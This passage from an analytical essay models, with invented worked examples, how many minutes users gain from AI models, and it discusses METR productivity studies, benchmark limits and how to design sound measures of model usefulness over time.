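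| Office work | Tasks and professionals' own versions | Experts and stand-ins for clients | Share of wins or of acceptable projects | Models from May 2024 to July 2026 | Slowing on GDPval, accelerating on freelance projects |
| Reliability tests | Tasks, each run five times | Mostly software | Score from 0 to 1 | Models from March 2024 to May 2026 | Nearly flat on one test, moderate gains on the other |
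| Task length | Tasks and human completion times | Mostly software | Hours of human work | 2019–2026 | Exponential, and faster since 2024 |
| Use and spending | Almost nothing | Customers and workers | Users, dollars and hours saved | 2023–2026 | Revenue growing fast, time saved per user flat |

The studies also measure different parts of what a person gets from a model. A formula for one person and one task makes this easier to see.

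### One user's gain in minutes

Suppose someone can either do a task alone or give it to a model. The number of minutes gained by using the model is, on average,

$$G = H - P - C - (1-p)R.$$

Here $H$ is the time the task takes the person alone, $P$ the time to instruct the model, $C$ the time to check the result, $R$ the time to redo a failure and $p$ the success rate. OpenAI estimated the time saved on GDPval in much the same way but left out the time spent writing instructions.

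The numbers in the following examples are invented. A newcomer to a codebase and an expert on it have the same bug to fix. Without a language model, the newcomer needs 60 minutes and the expert 20. With one, each spends 5 minutes writing instructions for the model. Checking its work takes the newcomer 15 minutes and the expert 12. If the model fails, they do the whole job by hand.

| Success rate | Newcomer's gain | Expert's gain |
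|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2 min | −11 min |
| 50% | 10 min | −7 min |
| 70% | 22 min | −3 min |
| 90% | 34 min | 1 min |

If each release raises the success rate by 20 points, the newcomer sees steady improvement, gaining another 12 minutes each time. The expert's result improves by 4 minutes a release, but the expert is still faster working alone than with any of the first three models. An expert who tries each new model, finds it slower and goes back to working by hand will see no progress until the fourth, which saves very little time.

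Even a perfect model would save this expert only 3 minutes, because instructing and checking it take 17 of the 20 minutes. For the programmer who often found it harder to explain a job to a coding assistant than to do it, $P$ was larger than $H$ on those jobs, so the assistant couldn't have saved time at any success rate.

Most capability tests measure only $p$, or how long tasks can get before $p$ falls to a half. Maintainers' reviews also measure $p$, but with a stricter definition of success. Productivity trials come closest to measuring $G$. If the expert wrongly believed that AI was helping and used it for every task, the model's success rate on tests would rise from 30% to 90%, while in a trial the expert would go from being much slower than without AI to being about as fast.

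Adoption depends on how many people think $G$ is above zero. A better model can attract people who gain only a little, which lowers the average gain among users. At a success rate of 70%, only the newcomer has a reason to use the model, and the average user saves 22 minutes. At 90%, both have a reason to use it, and the average falls to 17.5 minutes even though both are better off. This effect may also have lowered American workers' average time savings.

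### When checking can stop

The expert's largest cost is the 12 minutes of checking. Without it, errors go unnoticed and cause trouble later. If each one costs $L$ minutes, the gain is

$$G_{\text{unchecked}} = H - P - (1-p)L.$$

Suppose an unnoticed error costs the expert 500 minutes:

| Success rate | Gain with checking | Gain without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 min | −35 min |
| 95% | 2 min | −10 min |
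| 97.5% | 2.5 min | 2.5 min |
| 99% | 2.8 min | 10 min |
| 99.9% | 3 min | 14.5 min |

When the model's accuracy rises from 95% to 99%, the most time the expert can save by using it rises from 2 minutes to 10, although a benchmark score rises by only four points. Above 99%, the time saved levels off again, because it can't exceed the 15 minutes left after writing the instructions.

It is better to skip the check when $C > (1-p)(L-R)$. If an error wastes 5,000 minutes instead of 500, the model has to be right about 99.8% of the time. The jump therefore comes at different times for different jobs. Someone building a website for fun can stop reading the code long before a bank can, which may be one reason so many enthusiastic reports from the winter of 2025–26 were about personal projects.

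The expert also has to know that the model is good enough. To be 95% confident that it is right more than 97.5% of the time, the expert would need to check about 120 answers and find them all correct, which takes roughly 24 hours. Even a model with a true success rate of 99% would pass this test only about 30% of the time. By then there may be a newer model, whose errors the expert doesn't know. If a model flagged its own wrong answers, the expert could avoid much of this work, but agents have hardly improved at that on GAIA.

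### Tasks with no room for visible gain

As Willison found with Claude Opus 4.5, a better model makes little difference to tasks that models already do well. In 2025 a researcher discussing *A Bear Case* on LessWrong explained this in terms of "conceptual resolution", roughly how much detail a model can handle before it makes mistakes. Image generators have a similar limit. They learned to draw a few people correctly, but the old errors came back as the number of people grew. Language models likewise went from multiplying one-digit numbers to multiplying two-digit ones, but still failed when the numbers were long enough.

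The researcher thought resolution was still improving about as fast as before. But the amount of resolution tasks need varies by many orders of magnitude, and models already had enough for many tasks, so most people no longer noticed much difference when it doubled again.

The researcher's own work was close to the limit, so progress there felt very rapid. Between 2022 and 2024, models answered the researcher's mathematical questions with fake proofs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer questions about a large collection of notes, so getting back into an old project took much less than the usual day to a week. Claude Opus 4 could sometimes continue a draft proof correctly for a step or two. The researcher admitted a clearer task and better notes might explain some of that last improvement.

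Suppose resolution doubles every year, from 8 to 16, 32 and 64 on some scale. An office worker has many tasks that need a resolution below 8 and a few that need one above 1,000, so the models can do no more of them after three years than at the start. A researcher has 30 tasks spread evenly across those three doublings, so the models can do ten more of them each year.

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis accepted that resolution was improving, but thought it was improving more slowly than it had between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Ruthenis also thought that finer resolution helped much more with tasks such as answering questions about a document than with tasks such as proving a theorem. Neither of them had a way to measure resolution, so their experiences can't settle whether its improvement had slowed. Both views predict that people with easy tasks will notice less and less improvement.

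A commenter under the same essay made a stronger claim, that language models had most of their potential for general reasoning by GPT-3.5 and were now "asymptoting out around something". The commenter dismissed later improvements as harder mathematics and coding puzzles that let more kinds of people see what the models can do. That could be right about general reasoning, but a model that starts solving problems for more kinds of people has become more useful to them. Another reader objected that the commenter would accept as counterevidence only results that required something close to human-level AI, which rules out learning anything from gradual progress.

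### Harder requests

When people give harder work to better models, the overall error rate can stay the same while the time saved grows. Suppose the newcomer has two 60-minute tasks and two 150-minute tasks every day, and that instructing, checking and redoing take time in proportion to a task's length.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on short tasks | 70% | 90% |
| Success rate on long tasks | 30% | 50% |
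| Tasks worth handing over | The two short ones | All four |
| Success rate on those tasks | 70% | 70% |
| Time spent redoing failures | 36 min a day | 162 min a day |
| Time saved overall | 44 min a day | 118 min a day |

The new model saves the newcomer almost three times as much time as the old one, but it may be more frustrating to use, because the newcomer spends over four times as long redoing the tasks it fails.

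Some developers in the productivity trial of late 2025 told METR (2026) that they chose tasks that suited AI when they worked with agents. This affects any estimate based on the work people bring to a model. METR discusses one by Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who used conversations with Claude to estimate that it raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and estimated that it made those tasks five times as fast, which gives a gain of roughly $0.11 \times \ln 5$.

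METR objects that the tasks in this calculation are broad categories, such as translating written material. Claude may be five times as fast at translating a paragraph that someone pastes into it, but it wouldn't necessarily speed up all of a translator's earlier work by as much.

### Partial successes and other objections

In the formula's examples, a failed attempt has no value, but in practice it may need only a small repair. In METR's study of maintainers, the human-written changes were on average about 90% of the way to something the maintainers would merge, so a rejected change can be nearly finished.

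If the newcomer can repair a failure in 24 minutes instead of starting again, the gains at the four success rates become 23, 28, 33 and 38 minutes. The model is more useful at every stage, but each release adds only about 5 minutes instead of 12, because avoiding a failure saves less time. The expert still can't gain more than 3 minutes while checking every answer.

Models can also become more useful solely because their failures become easier to repair. If the newcomer's success rate stays at 50% but the time to repair a failure falls from 60 minutes to 20, the gain rises from 10 minutes to 30. A test that only counts passes would show no improvement, just as the merge rate did not reflect some of Claude Opus 4's progress.

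The formula also needs changing for METR's "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them cheap. Suppose a dashboard would take a researcher 300 minutes to build but is worth only 30 minutes of the researcher's time. If the model failed, the researcher would give up on the dashboard, so a better formula is

$$G = pV - P - C,$$

where $V$ is the value of the result in minutes. With a success rate of 80% and 5 minutes each for instructions and checking, the gain is 14 minutes. The original formula would give 230.

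METR found it hard to decide how much time spent waiting for an agent should count, and the formula leaves out the effort of switching to another job during the wait.

The quality of the work can change too. Some of METR's developers said their finished work had a different amount of documentation or testing when they used AI. METR also notes that people may use a tool that doesn't help them yet because they are learning it or expect it to improve. An expert who loses 3 minutes a task today might reasonably treat that time as practice, and could later instruct the model faster.

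### What a sound measure would need

To compare usefulness over several years, researchers would have to give people the same tasks with each new model, because people will otherwise choose tasks that suit the models they have. METR did this on a small scale in its pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, and nobody had to give up AI. METR has also considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers couldn't then withhold particular tasks, but those who rely on AI would be even less willing to join, and the study would need more people. METR also expects trials without AI to become more expensive as the extra effort of working by hand grows.

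The tasks should be private, and some should be far beyond current models so that scores have room to rise. In the discussion of *A Bear Case*, one reader suggested having models play new games, take jobs on freelance platforms and try to graduate from remote universities. A METR researcher wanted to measure the first two, and thought good measurements could show whether models' ability to generalise was improving steadily or levelling off. The Remote Labor Index has since tested models on freelance projects, though without live clients.

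Each round should include frozen models from earlier rounds, without telling the judges which model they are judging, to show how far their standards have moved. As a stricter check, Chen and colleagues suggest having people rate the same saved answers to the same prompts at different dates. If some of those answers had known flaws, researchers could see whether people were noticing more errors or just expecting more. Chen and colleagues would also ask separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable.

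They don't think researchers should remove every change in standards, because people's needs may really have grown. They recommend publishing one score by a fixed standard and another by the current one. The same approach could apply to code, since METR warns that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more of it.

The score also has to include the human time spent on instructions, checking and repairs. METR suggests measuring how long it takes to reach a finished code change, including revisions, instead of judging one attempt. Minutes saved on a fixed task can't exceed the time the task takes by hand, but the number of acceptable jobs completed per hour of human attention has no such limit. By that measure, the expert goes from 3 jobs an hour by hand to 6 with the 99% model and no checking, and the number could keep rising as instructions got shorter.

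Usefulness can also be measured in money, which has no fixed ceiling. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their pay to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive much of the value and because it used Claude's estimates of people's salaries. It suggests asking employers as well, and taking AI away from some respondents for a month so that their answers have consequences. METR also hopes to survey the same people again, which would test their forecasts for March 2027.

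Even a good measure needs many models to tell slowing progress from steady progress. Suppose a study like METR's review of merge rates measures each model's score with a standard error of $s = 5$ points, and compares $k$ models at each of three equally spaced dates. To see whether progress slowed, researchers subtract the first gain from the second. The middle score counts twice in that calculation, so the standard error is

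$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+4+1}{k}} = 5\sqrt{\frac{6}{k}}.$$

Suppose scores rise by 20 points between the first and second of three dates, then by 10 between the second and third. One model at the first date and one at the last are enough to show progress. But with one model at each date, the 10-point slowdown has a standard error of about 12 points. Researchers would need six models at each date, or 18 in all, to cut the standard error to half the slowdown. If sampling error were the only noise, testing each model on four times as many tasks would reduce that total to about five. But METR's study had another source of noise, because GPT-5's weak code quality also affected the trend.
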